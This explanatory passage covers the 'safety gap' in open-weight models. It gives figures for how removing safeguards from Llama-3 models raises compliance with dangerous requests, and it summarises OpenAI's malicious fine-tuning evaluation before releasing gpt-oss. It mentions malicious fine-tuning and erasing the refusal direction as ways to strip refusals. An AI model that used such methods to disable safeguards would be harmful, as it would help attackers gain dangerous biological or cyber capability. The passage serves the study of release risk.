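The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes a model's safeguards. In Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, accuracy on biology questions rose with size from about 55% to 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed that accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from usually under 5% to as much as 95%.

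Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The gap is then about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90) for the smallest model and about 0.77 (0.85 × 0.90) for the largest. With safeguards, multiplying by the 5% compliance rate gives less than 0.05 for both. A developer who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between them, although the largest model is considerably more dangerous without its safeguards.

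The measure is rough. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice and mostly harmless, so a good score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a dangerous task. A model that complied 95% of the time but guessed every answer would still score 0.24. Multiple-choice accuracy also missed some of the damage from fine-tuning, which, unlike erasing the refusal direction, typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless open questions by 10 to 30 percentage points.

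OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) describes an early example of a release decision that took the worst case into account. It examines whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

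OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Its malicious fine-tuning brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's abilities. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 model on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three. The company had judged o3 to be below "High". Hacking practice brought little improvement, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

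OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. This argument holds even if an attacker removes every safeguard, provided the simulated attacker is at least as good as a real one. OpenAI acknowledged that it used a fairly small training set and simple tools, and that restoring the dangerous material it had filtered out of pretraining might have raised the model's abilities further.

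On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given the other models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But adding only a little is a weak reason to release a model if every developer uses the same reason. Ten releases that each add 2 points to a test score add 20 points together, and OpenAI warned that a series of small advances could bring open models to "High" or beyond. It expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. Developers could then no longer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous without its safeguards, and would need safeguards that survive tampering.
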